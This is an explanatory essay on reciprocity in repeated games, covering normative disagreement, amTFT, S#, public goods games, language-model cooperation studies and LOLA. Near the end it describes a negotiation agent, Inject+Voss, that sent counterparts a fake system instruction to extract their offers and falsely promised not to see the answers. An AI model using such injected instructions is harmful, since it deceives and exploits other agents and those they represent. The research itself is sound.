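In both games, it is still clear which move is cooperative. That is no longer true in Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to attend a concert together but have different favourite composers. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, describe two versions:

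| Version | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Neither choice is an attack in itself. If one friend goes to Bach and the other to Stravinsky, each can say that the other failed to cooperate.

The friends can easily solve the symmetric version by taking turns or by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives them an average of 2.5 points each. Any impartial standard, meaning one that ignores which player is which, leads to an even split like this.

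In the asymmetric version, different impartial standards lead to different choices. Bach gives the larger total (5 points instead of 4), but Stravinsky gives more to the player who earns less (2 points instead of 1). Tossing a coin between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. These have the largest product, which is the mathematician John Nash's criterion. Impartiality still rules out some demands. If one way of cooperating gave the players 15 and 10 points and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial standard would favour the second.

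When players can also attack each other, this kind of disagreement can start a feud. Suppose Emma and Frank play a repeated game in which each can cooperate or take. Emma's points come first:

| | Frank cooperates | Frank takes |
|---|---|---|
| Emma cooperates | 4, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Emma takes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Emma and Frank each earn more in any single round by taking, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual taking, so this is an unequal prisoner's dilemma. Emma thinks fair play means earning the largest total, so she thinks both should always cooperate. Frank thinks it means equal shares, which they get if he takes in every third round while Emma always cooperates. Each then earns 8 points every three rounds.

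Emma and Frank each play tit for tat by their own standard. Emma takes whenever Frank took in the previous round. Frank takes whenever Emma took in the previous round, and also in every third round.

| Round | Emma | Frank | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 4, 2 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 4, 2 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Takes what he considers his share | 0, 4 |
| 4 | Punishes him for round 3 | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
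| 5 | Cooperates | Punishes her for round 4 | 0, 4 |
| 6 | Punishes him for round 5 | Takes what he considers his share | 1, 1 |
| 7 and later | Takes | Takes | 1, 1 |

Neither player made a mistake, and by their own standards neither attacked first. Yet they end up with only 1 point each per round. They would have scored 4 and 2 if both had followed Emma's standard, or about 2.7 each if both had followed Frank's.

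The remedies for noise don't solve this problem. Emma could end a feud by sometimes forgiving Frank, but he would take again three rounds later and might start another. Contrition fails because each player is in good standing by their own record. Their feud resembles one that follows a misperception, except that Emma and Frank agree on all the facts.

### Tit for tat in complex environments

In most real situations, nobody labels the moves "cooperate" and "defect". A player takes a long series of small actions, and whether they amount to cooperation depends on their effects. Damer (2019) says in *Cooperation in Games* that tit for tat applies only to symmetric games with a cooperative move. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduces approximate Markov tit for tat (amTFT), which extends the strategy to games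 in which a program first has to learn what cooperation looks like.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The amTFT method uses it to prepare two ways of playing, then switches between them during a match:

1. Before the match, train a cooperative way of playing by having two copies play together and rewarding each for their combined score. Train a selfish one by rewarding each copy only for its own score.
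2. Start the match by playing cooperatively.
3. Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative way of playing, simulate the game from that point, once with the partner's actual action and once with the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's expected score is its gain from the departure.
4. Add up these gains. If the total passes a set threshold, play selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
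5. Return to cooperation and reset the total to zero.

amTFT never attacks first, it retaliates, and it forgives after each punishment. It punishes only when its estimate of the partner's gain from defecting passes a threshold, which makes it lenient because the estimates contain errors. A higher threshold leads it to punish fewer cooperating partners by mistake, but also lets a partner gain more without being punished. A longer punishment deters defection better but does more harm when it is mistaken. Unlike tit for tat, amTFT returns to cooperation after the punishment whatever the partner did in the meantime, so a constant defector can exploit it repeatedly.

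Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins, a game in which two players move around a small grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. They compared amTFT with programs that always played cooperatively or selfishly, and with a version of grim trigger that switched permanently to selfish play the first time the partner's action differed from the one it predicted.

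| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a selfish player, relative to playing selfishly too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT both cooperated well with a copy of itself and made cooperation profitable for its partner. The results followed the same pattern in a version of the video game Pong where scoring earned a player 1 point and took 2 from the opponent. Players cooperated in this game by gently hitting the ball back and forth.

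Grim trigger did badly in Coins because players can cooperate in many ways, and it treated any unexpected step as an attack. The amTFT program measures how much the partner gains, so it tolerates a partner who reaches the same result in another way. This helps with the third rule, because a player can recognise an attack by its effect even if it has never seen that action before.

However, the method assumes, as Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge, that all ways of cooperating are compatible and divide the total in the same way. They define cooperation as maximising the combined score, which suits symmetric games, and say that designers may need a different definition for other games. An amTFT program with Emma's standard would count Frank's turn in round 3 as a gain of 2 points at her expense, and punish him if that passed its threshold.

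Damer suggests judging the other player's intentions instead. His programs estimate how much weight an opponent gives to the program's payoff compared with its own, then give the opponent's payoff a slightly higher weight in return. A weight of 1 means the opponent cares about both payoffs equally, and −1 means it cares only about the difference between them. But a preference for equal shares doesn't fit well on this scale. When Frank takes, he gains 2 points and Emma loses 4, so he would appear to give her payoff less than half the weight of his own.

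### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Companies might train agents separately and let them interact only after deployment. Stastny and colleagues studied this situation in four environments. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, a repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and a modified Coins, have several.

In the modified Coins game, two coins appear at a time. Both players must step onto the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, but only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". The players earn the largest total by always collecting the cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more from it. Under a standard that favours equality, the other player may collect a disagreement coin now and then, as Frank takes in every third round.

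An adapted version of amTFT lets its designer choose what counts as cooperation. Some agents using it aimed for the largest total payoff, and others for that total minus a penalty for inequality. Other agents learned with LOLA, which takes account of how an agent's behaviour affects what its opponent learns and has no explicit standard of fairness.

Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coins. In the other two environments, separately trained agents with the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different standards did much worse. Even LOLA agents often failed to coordinate in Bach or Stravinsky, because separate training runs had settled on different concerts.

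This table gives scores for amTFT agents in the modified Coins game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result by either standard. An agent marked "either" could switch between the two standards.

| First player's standard | Second player: largest total | Second player: less inequality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
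| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different standards led to failure in one arrangement (0.12) but not in the other (0.92). The example of Emma and Frank suggests why. If Emma had wanted equal shares and Frank the largest total, Frank would never have taken anything, and Emma would have had nothing to punish. Disagreement about fairness seems most harmful when each player's standard favours that player.

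A flexible agent, which Stastny and colleagues call "norm-adaptive", starts with one standard from a list of acceptable ones. If the opponent's behaviour fits another standard on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list instead of retaliating. It punishes the opponent only if it still considers the behaviour a defection after this check. In the arrangement that scored 0.12, making the second player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents shared no acceptable standard.

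Flexible agents are easier to exploit. An agent that accepts either standard will end up following the opponent's if the opponent accepts only one. In a long match of the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a player can be flexible or insist on the concert it prefers. Two flexible players are equally likely to settle on either concert. If we ignore the rounds they need to reach agreement, the average payoffs are:

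| | Second player is flexible | Second player insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First player insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken. Each player does better by insisting if the other is flexible, and both get nothing if both insist. When players can be flexible about fairness, they therefore conflict over how stubborn to be instead of which concert to choose. Stastny and colleagues conclude that agents cannot entirely avoid this trade-off between cooperating with many kinds of partner and resisting exploitation.

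A player can limit what it concedes by accepting only impartial standards, though it may be hard to tell whether an opponent holds a standard sincerely or chose it for its own gain. Each agent in the experiments also knew the other's payoffs, an advantage it might not have in practice.

### One program for many games

Even when players agree about what is fair, a program may not know in advance which game it will play. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across a wide range of games with two players and two moves each. A 2017 preprint of the paper counts 144 such games, which differ in how the players rank the four possible outcomes. The algorithms played matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and the researchers ranked them on six measures, including average score, worst-case performance and success in an evolving population.

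| Algorithm | Mean rank, all measures | Rank by average score in 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Generalised tit for tat | 15.3 | 11, 14, 22 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 17.6 | 9, 17, 24 |
| Random moves | 24.4 | 24, 25, 25 |

Generalised tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the whole set of games. They fell further behind in longer matches because they did not adapt to their opponents. Bully probably ranked so high because many of its opponents learned to give way, as Littman and Stone's analysis predicts. Bully's worst-case rank was much lower and fell to 20th in the longest matches.

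S++ succeeded by choosing among many strategies, called "experts", which it computes from the game's payoffs. Some experts offer a fair arrangement, while others bully the opponent or learn a reply to its behaviour. S++'s aspiration level is the average payoff it currently treats as achievable. It rules out experts that could not reach this level, follows one of the rest for several rounds, and then moves the level part of the way towards what it earned. For example, if the level was 4 points, S++ earned 2 and the old level had a weight of 0.9, the new level would be 3.8.

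In chicken, two copies of S++ first try to bully each other, then switch to fair strategies when bullying fails. S++ learns to give way to Bully, and it bullies at least one of the other learning algorithms. So S++, the most successful algorithm in this comparison, did not follow the rule against attacking first, at least in chicken. But it tended to keep cooperating once mutual cooperation was established, which the preprint calls loyalty.

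S++ did less well with people. In four repeated games of at least 50 rounds, it and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, although people playing one another didn't cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues then added "cheap talk", non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The new version, S#, sends its partner the plans of the expert it is following. It also favors experts that fit its partner's latest proposal.

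Three studies tested S# with a total of 220 people. In the last study, 66 people played chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game without being told whether their partner was a person or a program. Talking doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether people played with each other or with S#. This supports the third rule across several games, since players did better when they could explain their intentions.

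Pairs of S# programs cooperated more than pairs of people. According to the preprint, this was because many people abandoned successful cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. The preprint estimates that human pairs would have done nearly as well as S# pairs if people had kept cooperating once it was working and had kept their promises.

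*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* reports that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people without messages. In its game, players can settle for a fair but inefficient arrangement or try for a better but riskier one, a choice similar to that in the stag hunt. Results may also differ when people know that their partner is a machine. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) says that people often apply norms of reciprocity differently to machines, and that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation.

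### How unequal can the players be?

*Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* notes that many models of direct reciprocity treat the players as interchangeable. In practice, one player may have more to contribute or make more valuable contributions. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied games in which players decide how much of an endowment to put into a common fund. Hauser and colleagues argue that reciprocity needs players who are equal enough to face similar consequences when they cooperate or defect.

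For example, in a two-player game, each player receives an endowment every round and chooses how much of it to contribute to a shared fund. The fund multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divides the total equally between the players. If both have a productivity of 1.6 and their endowments total 100 points, they earn 80 each by contributing everything. A player with an endowment of 85 would therefore rather contribute nothing and keep the 85. The other player cannot deter this, because the worst it can do is stop contributing too.

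More generally, suppose both players use grim trigger, with full contributions counting as cooperation. Write e for a player's endowment and r for its productivity, which is between 1 and 2. Player 1 gains nothing by stopping if

δ × r₂ × e₂ ≥ (2 − r₁) × e₁,

and the same must hold with the players exchanged. The left side is what player 1 stands to lose in future when player 2 stops contributing, and the right side is what player 1 saves by keeping its own endowment (both sides are doubled). With productivities of 1.6 and δ = 0.9, the richer player can have up to 3.6 times as much as the poorer one, or about 78% of the total.

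Unequal endowments can help when productivity differs too. Suppose the first player's productivity is 1.9 and the second's is 1.3.

| Endowments | Each player's payoff if both contribute everything | What the richer player earns if nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 75, 25 | 87.5 | 75 |
| 25, 75 | 72.5 | 75 |

The players earn most when the more productive one has more to contribute. If the less productive one has 75 points, that player prefers no cooperation. Similarly, Hauser and colleagues found that overall welfare was highest when more productive players received larger endowments, and that cooperation quickly broke down when less productive players received them.

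Sometimes cooperation requires unequal endowments. At δ = 0.3, players with these productivities could not sustain full contributions with 50 points each, because the less productive one would gain by stopping. They could sustain them if the more productive player had 60 points and the other had 40.

The effect of inequality also depends on how contributions turn into benefits. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) found that inequality can raise the group's total payoff when benefits grow in proportion to contributions. When the group had to reach a threshold to receive the benefit, inequality lowered the total.

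## How do current AI systems play repeated games?

Most of the programs described so far either follow a fixed rule or have learned by practising a particular game. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly from text. Researchers can have one play a repeated game without further training by describing the rules in words. Before each round, they send it the payoffs, the moves so far and a request for its next move. They often give the moves neutral names such as "Option J" and "Option F", so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" don't influence the choice.

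### Models differ most in how much they cooperate

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining games, coordination games and four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most matches lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds in advance.

The models played similarly in competitive and coordination games. The standard deviation of their coordination scores was only 6% of the average. But in the ten games that tested cooperation, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). For comparison, Affonso cites an average of about 37% for people in single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

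The table shows how often some of the models cooperated overall, and how often they did so right after the other player cooperated or defected.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
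| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The overall rates are not fully comparable, because the models faced different opponents. Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played only fixed strategies such as tit for tat and always defect, once for each combination of game and opponent. The other 16 models also played each other, five times per combination. A model that answers in kind cooperates more when its opponents do. But this can't explain most of the gap, since GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated even with a player who had just cooperated. (The paper gives a total of 51,906 matches, although its two parts add up to about 57,900.)

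Models from the same developer did not always cooperate at similar rates. Cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. It fell across OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, and its two small ones close to 40%. Affonso warns that a company upgrading its model could unknowingly replace a cooperative agent with an uncooperative one.

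The models also differed in the last round, after which nobody can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half the time in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. The rational players in the theory of Kreps and his colleagues behave similarly, cooperating while a good reputation is useful and defecting at the end. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds, while people typically do so in 10% to 20%.

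Affonso suggests that Anthropic's larger models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not apply backward induction. The 57% may understate how willing Opus 4.6 was to cooperate at the end, since some of its opponents had been defecting all along.

### Most models forgive little

Akata and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) that GPT-4 tended to be unforgiving after a single defection, according to Anwar and Georgalos's *Playing Against the Machine* (2026). Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) reported that models from different developers had distinct styles in tournaments.

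Both findings broadly hold for newer models, although the style of a developer's models can change between versions. None of the models in the table forgave more than about 6% of defections. Anwar and Georgalos found that GPT-5.2 punished a defection for longer than people did. One exception is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which in Affonso's games cooperated after 22% of defections but after only 14% of cooperative moves, so a partner would have had good reason to defect.

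These rates show that the models retaliate but not for how long, so we can't use them to tell tit for tat from grim trigger. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they forgave fewer than 3% of defections, but groups GPT-4.1, which forgave 1.5%, with the models that play much like tit for tat.

Forgiving so little does limited harm in games without errors, such as Affonso's, but could do more harm in games where players sometimes defect by accident. If two players forgave 4.5% of defections, the rate for Opus 4.6, and otherwise played tit for tat, a single accidental defection would lead to 21 retaliations on average, so the retaliation would usually last until the end of a ten-round match.

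*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports more favourable results: language models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies in a tournament, and were nice, provocable and generous. But the main text doesn't name the models, and some of their average scores look too high. One model reportedly averaged 4.25 points a round while cooperating 81% of the time. With the paper's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates that often can average at most about 3.4.

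### Payoff size, language and instructions

In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change how players behave. With payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger still deters a first attack when δ is at least 1/2. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds for language models.

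Researchers ran 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages, always between two copies of the same model. The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which each player tried to keep its penalties low. The researchers multiplied the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

The second column of the table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten penalty sizes. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the cooperation rate was when the prompt called players cooperative instead of selfish.

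| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation | Effect of "cooperative", no penalty above 1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37%, 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44%, 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68%, 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40%, 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, 91% | −44 | −30 |

All five models changed their behaviour with the size of the penalties, but in different ways. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size, while Qwen cooperated slightly less as the penalties grew. Averaging the models hides much of this effect because their changes partly cancel out.

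When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. Qwen and Grok also did so with larger penalties. Han and colleagues could not identify the cause. The word "cooperative" may be ambiguous in this story, since a cooperative suspect is usually one who helps the police. But that alone would not explain why larger penalties reversed the effect for Claude and Gemini.

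Within each model, changing the penalties also had about twice as much effect in some languages as in others, and for four of the five models the effect was largest in English. The wording of the prompts may explain some of these differences, because the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but asked the players to maximise a reward.

### Are the models responding to the game?

Language models have presumably read many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat and Axelrod's tournaments. If a model plays well in a short game with familiar payoffs, it may be working out a good response or only repeating what it has read. Giving the moves neutral names doesn't rule out repetition, because the payoffs are still recognisable. A better test is to change the game so that a different strategy scores best, and see whether the model's play changes too.

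How much people cooperate depends strongly on the continuation probability, the chance that the game goes on for another round. Anwar and Georgalos report that changing this probability did not affect GPT-4's play in the experiments by Akata and colleagues, and had little effect on GPT-3.5's play in a 2023 study. Both models are old, and Gemini 3 Pro's switch to defection in the final round suggests that the number of rounds left does affect how some newer models play.

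Another way is to change partners after every round, so that nobody can retaliate against the player who attacked them. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared small models that anyone can download and run with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. The prompts called the moves "blue" and "yellow" and never named the game.

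| Player | Cooperation with the same partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated about half as often when their partners kept changing. None of the five models that Gao and Raffo tested showed a similar drop, and two cooperated more. These results seem to come from a single 100-round run per model and condition, so chance could explain some of the differences. They also provide little evidence of how the most cooperative models would respond to an attack. For example, Qwen always cooperated, but its partners never defected, so it is unclear whether it would retaliate.

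Huynh, Pham and colleagues varied the incentives more systematically in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, an average of 20 per player, the players keep their remaining units. Otherwise, they all lose them with probability p.

When the risk p is 0.1, players expect to keep 36 units each if nobody contributes, compared with 20 if they share the cost of reaching the target. When p is 0.9, they expect to keep 4 units each if nobody contributes. Reaching the target is therefore best for the group only if p is above one half.

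One study tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when there was no risk, so they gave up money for nothing. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice paid more at a given risk, but they still contributed about the same amount.

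The prompt may have encouraged this, because it said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split, but more neutral wording made little difference. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. With that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

The models also adapted poorly to their partners. In some matches, any contribution was wasted because scripted partners gave either nothing or enough to reach the target without the model's help. Every model still contributed something. A model that always contributes its share will succeed when it plays with copies of itself, so this success does not show that it can protect itself from partners who contribute nothing.

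Such habits could also hurt a model in competition with others, because players who contribute less than the rest of their group always earn more than the others on average. In a simulated population of one six-player group, where agents copied more successful ones, the model that contributed least came to dominate. In a larger population with randomly mixed groups, a model that contributed exactly its share did better when the risk was moderate or high.

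Models may be able to describe tit for tat without playing it. Han and colleagues compared each player's ten moves with always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Most players did not cleanly match any of these strategies, and about 95% of those labelled as closest to tit for tat did not follow it exactly. A player's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. Some larger models seem more responsive to the other player. In Affonso's games, for example, whether Opus 4.6 cooperated depended strongly on the other player's last move.

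### How people treat AI partners

Several studies have found that people exploit cooperative machines. A 2021 study, described in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, found that people trusted AI partners as much as human ones but betrayed them much more often. *Exploiting the machine* (2026) also found that people expected programs to cooperate and defected against them more, but its data are from 2022 and its programs were not language models.

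People do not always cooperate less with AI than with other people. In a 2025 study that Ophelia Deroy co-wrote, participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, but participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that participants behaved similarly towards partners labelled as human and partners labelled as AI. In both cases, the most common pattern was to expect cooperation and to cooperate.

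An agent's behaviour also affects how much people cooperate with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. They cooperated with "fair" language-model agents about as much as with other people, but less with both selfish agents and agents that almost always cooperated.

Anwar and Georgalos studied longer relationships, in which partners could respond to each other's moves. They recruited 234 people to play seven matches of the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8 with either GPT-5.2 or another person.

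| Partner | Conversation | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each match | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 8 percentage points less than with GPT-5.2 |

The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0. By the earlier basin-of-attraction method, cooperating had the higher expected payoff if the partner had more than a 27% chance of cooperating until attacked. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 90% of matches and rarely defected first, so people who defected against it without talking probably earned less than they would have by cooperating.

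A single conversation before the match removed most of this defection. Talking again before every round barely increased cooperation further, although it had done so in an earlier experiment between people. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that more talks made little difference because GPT-5.2 was already predictable. It generally played like tit for tat and followed the rule it had stated. This supports the third rule, as did the earlier experiments with S#.

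GPT-5.2's small advantage over a human partner was no longer statistically detectable in the last three matches. The experiment also had no group of people who played each other without talking, so it cannot show whether people treat a silent AI worse than a silent person.

Participants seem to have used different strategies with people than with GPT-5.2. When they could talk before every round, an estimated 40% played tit for tat with another person, but none did with GPT-5.2. An estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally with GPT-5.2, compared with 15% with a person. These estimates are uncertain because a player who is never attacked makes the same moves under either strategy. People kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

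### Do warm negotiators win?

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, based a negotiation competition on Axelrod's tournaments. They recruited 253 people to write instructions for AI agents, which negotiated with each other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. The 2025 version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. In a June 2026 press release on GlobeNewswire, MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 for the version published in PNAS.

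The researchers defined warmth as being friendly, sympathetic or sociable and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth. A high score therefore reflects how the agent was told to behave, and does not necessarily mean that it made generous offers.

Warm agents reached agreement more often. They also earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than colder ones, so their higher overall scores came from making more deals. For example, an agent that earns 50 points in 80% of its negotiations averages 40, while one that earns 60 points in half of them averages 30.

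Vaccaro and colleagues say their findings strongly support Axelrod's observation that nice programs scored highest. The comparison holds in one respect. Warm agents gained less from each deal but failed less often to reach one, which would have left both sides with nothing. Tit for tat similarly won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring its opponent in any single match.

But a friendly negotiator can still drive a hard bargain, so warmth is not the same as never defecting first. The press release describes a successful agent called Therapist 2.0, whose instructions were to build rapport and then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible. The negotiations were also single encounters, so agents had no later meeting in which to retaliate or forgive. They could only walk away, as many did from an agent called The Art of the Deal, which had instructions to be ruthless.

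The overall winner had instructions to analyse both sides' interests and set its limits before negotiating, and to keep this analysis hidden from the other agent. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. Only about 7% of agents claimed more value, and about 3% left a better impression on their counterparts.

Another agent, Inject+Voss, came closer to an unprovoked attack. It sent its counterparts a fake system instruction to list their opening, middle and best offers, and falsely promised that it would not see the answers. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its counterparts' ratings placed it in the bottom 4%. The ratings lowered its place in the competition but did not affect future deals, because the agents did not meet again.

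## Can AI agents learn to cooperate without being exploited?

Designers built reciprocity into approximate Markov tit for tat and S++, and Harper and colleagues trained their tournament strategies against a library of fixed opponents. The problem is harder when two agents learn at the same time, because the best way to treat a partner then depends on what the partner is about to learn.

### Why independent learners defect

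A common method in reinforcement learning is to estimate how an agent's reward would change if each of its parameters (its adjustable numbers) increased slightly, and then to move each parameter a small step in the direction that should raise the reward. An agent that does only this is called a naive learner, because it estimates these changes as if the other agent were fixed.

Suppose Alice and Bob each cooperate half the time, whatever happened before. If Alice cooperates with probability p and Bob with probability q, she averages

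3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The slope of Alice's average with respect to p is −(1 + q), or −1.5 when q is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, Alice lowers p from 0.5 to 0.35. If Bob stayed at 0.5, her average would rise from 2.25 points to 2.48. But Bob makes the same calculation and also moves to 0.35, so both averages fall to 1.93. The slope is negative for every value of q, so both players keep lowering their probabilities of cooperating until they always defect and earn 1 point a round.

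Agents that remember earlier rounds could learn to reciprocate, but they usually don't. Early in training, an agent's moves hardly depend on what its partner did, so the partner has no reason to cooperate, and both learn to defect before either has learned to reward cooperation.

The same process can ruin a joint project even when the agents want almost the same thing. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that provide a service together. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower choice sets the quality of the service. Each agent earns that quality, plus 4 if it chose the lower number or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each earns 9, but either could earn 10 by dropping to 6. The other then has reason to drop to 5, and so on until both choose 0 and earn 2. Typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own reward end up at 0.

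### Taking the other's learning into account

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, the method that some of the agents in Stastny and colleagues' fairness experiments used. At each update, a LOLA agent does the following:

1. Estimate how its own reward depends on its own parameters, as a naive learner would.
2. Predict the other agent's next update, assuming that the other is a naive learner.
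3. Work out how changing its own parameters would change that update.
4. Estimate what the resulting change in the other's behaviour would be worth to it.
5. Adjust its parameters by the sum of the direct effect and this indirect one.

If each agent has a single parameter, θ₁ and θ₂, and their average rewards are V₁ and V₂, the first agent's update is

α × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + αη × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂,

where α is its own step size and η is the step size it expects the other to use. A naive learner has only the first term.

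To see why the second term leads to reciprocity, suppose Alice can adjust r, how strongly she responds to Bob's last move. She cooperates with probability ½ + r/2 after he cooperates and ½ − r/2 after he defects. At r = 0 she ignores him, and at r = 1 she copies his last move. Bob still cooperates at random, with probability ½.

Alice then cooperates in half the rounds whatever r is, so r has no effect on her current reward and a naive learner would not change it. But r affects what Bob learns. In a long match, the slope of his reward with respect to his own rate of cooperation is 3.5r − 1.5, so his next update makes him less cooperative if r is below 3/7 and more cooperative if it is above. At r = 0, Alice's reward rises by 3.5 points per unit of Bob's cooperation, so the second term is αη × 3.5 × 3.5. With both step sizes at 0.1, one update raises r by about 0.12, which moves Alice towards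 tit for tat.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma where each player scores −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play in a way consistent with tit for tat 81% of the time, versus 21% for pairs of naive learners. The table gives average scores from another test, of whether an agent gains by choosing a different learning method.

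| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
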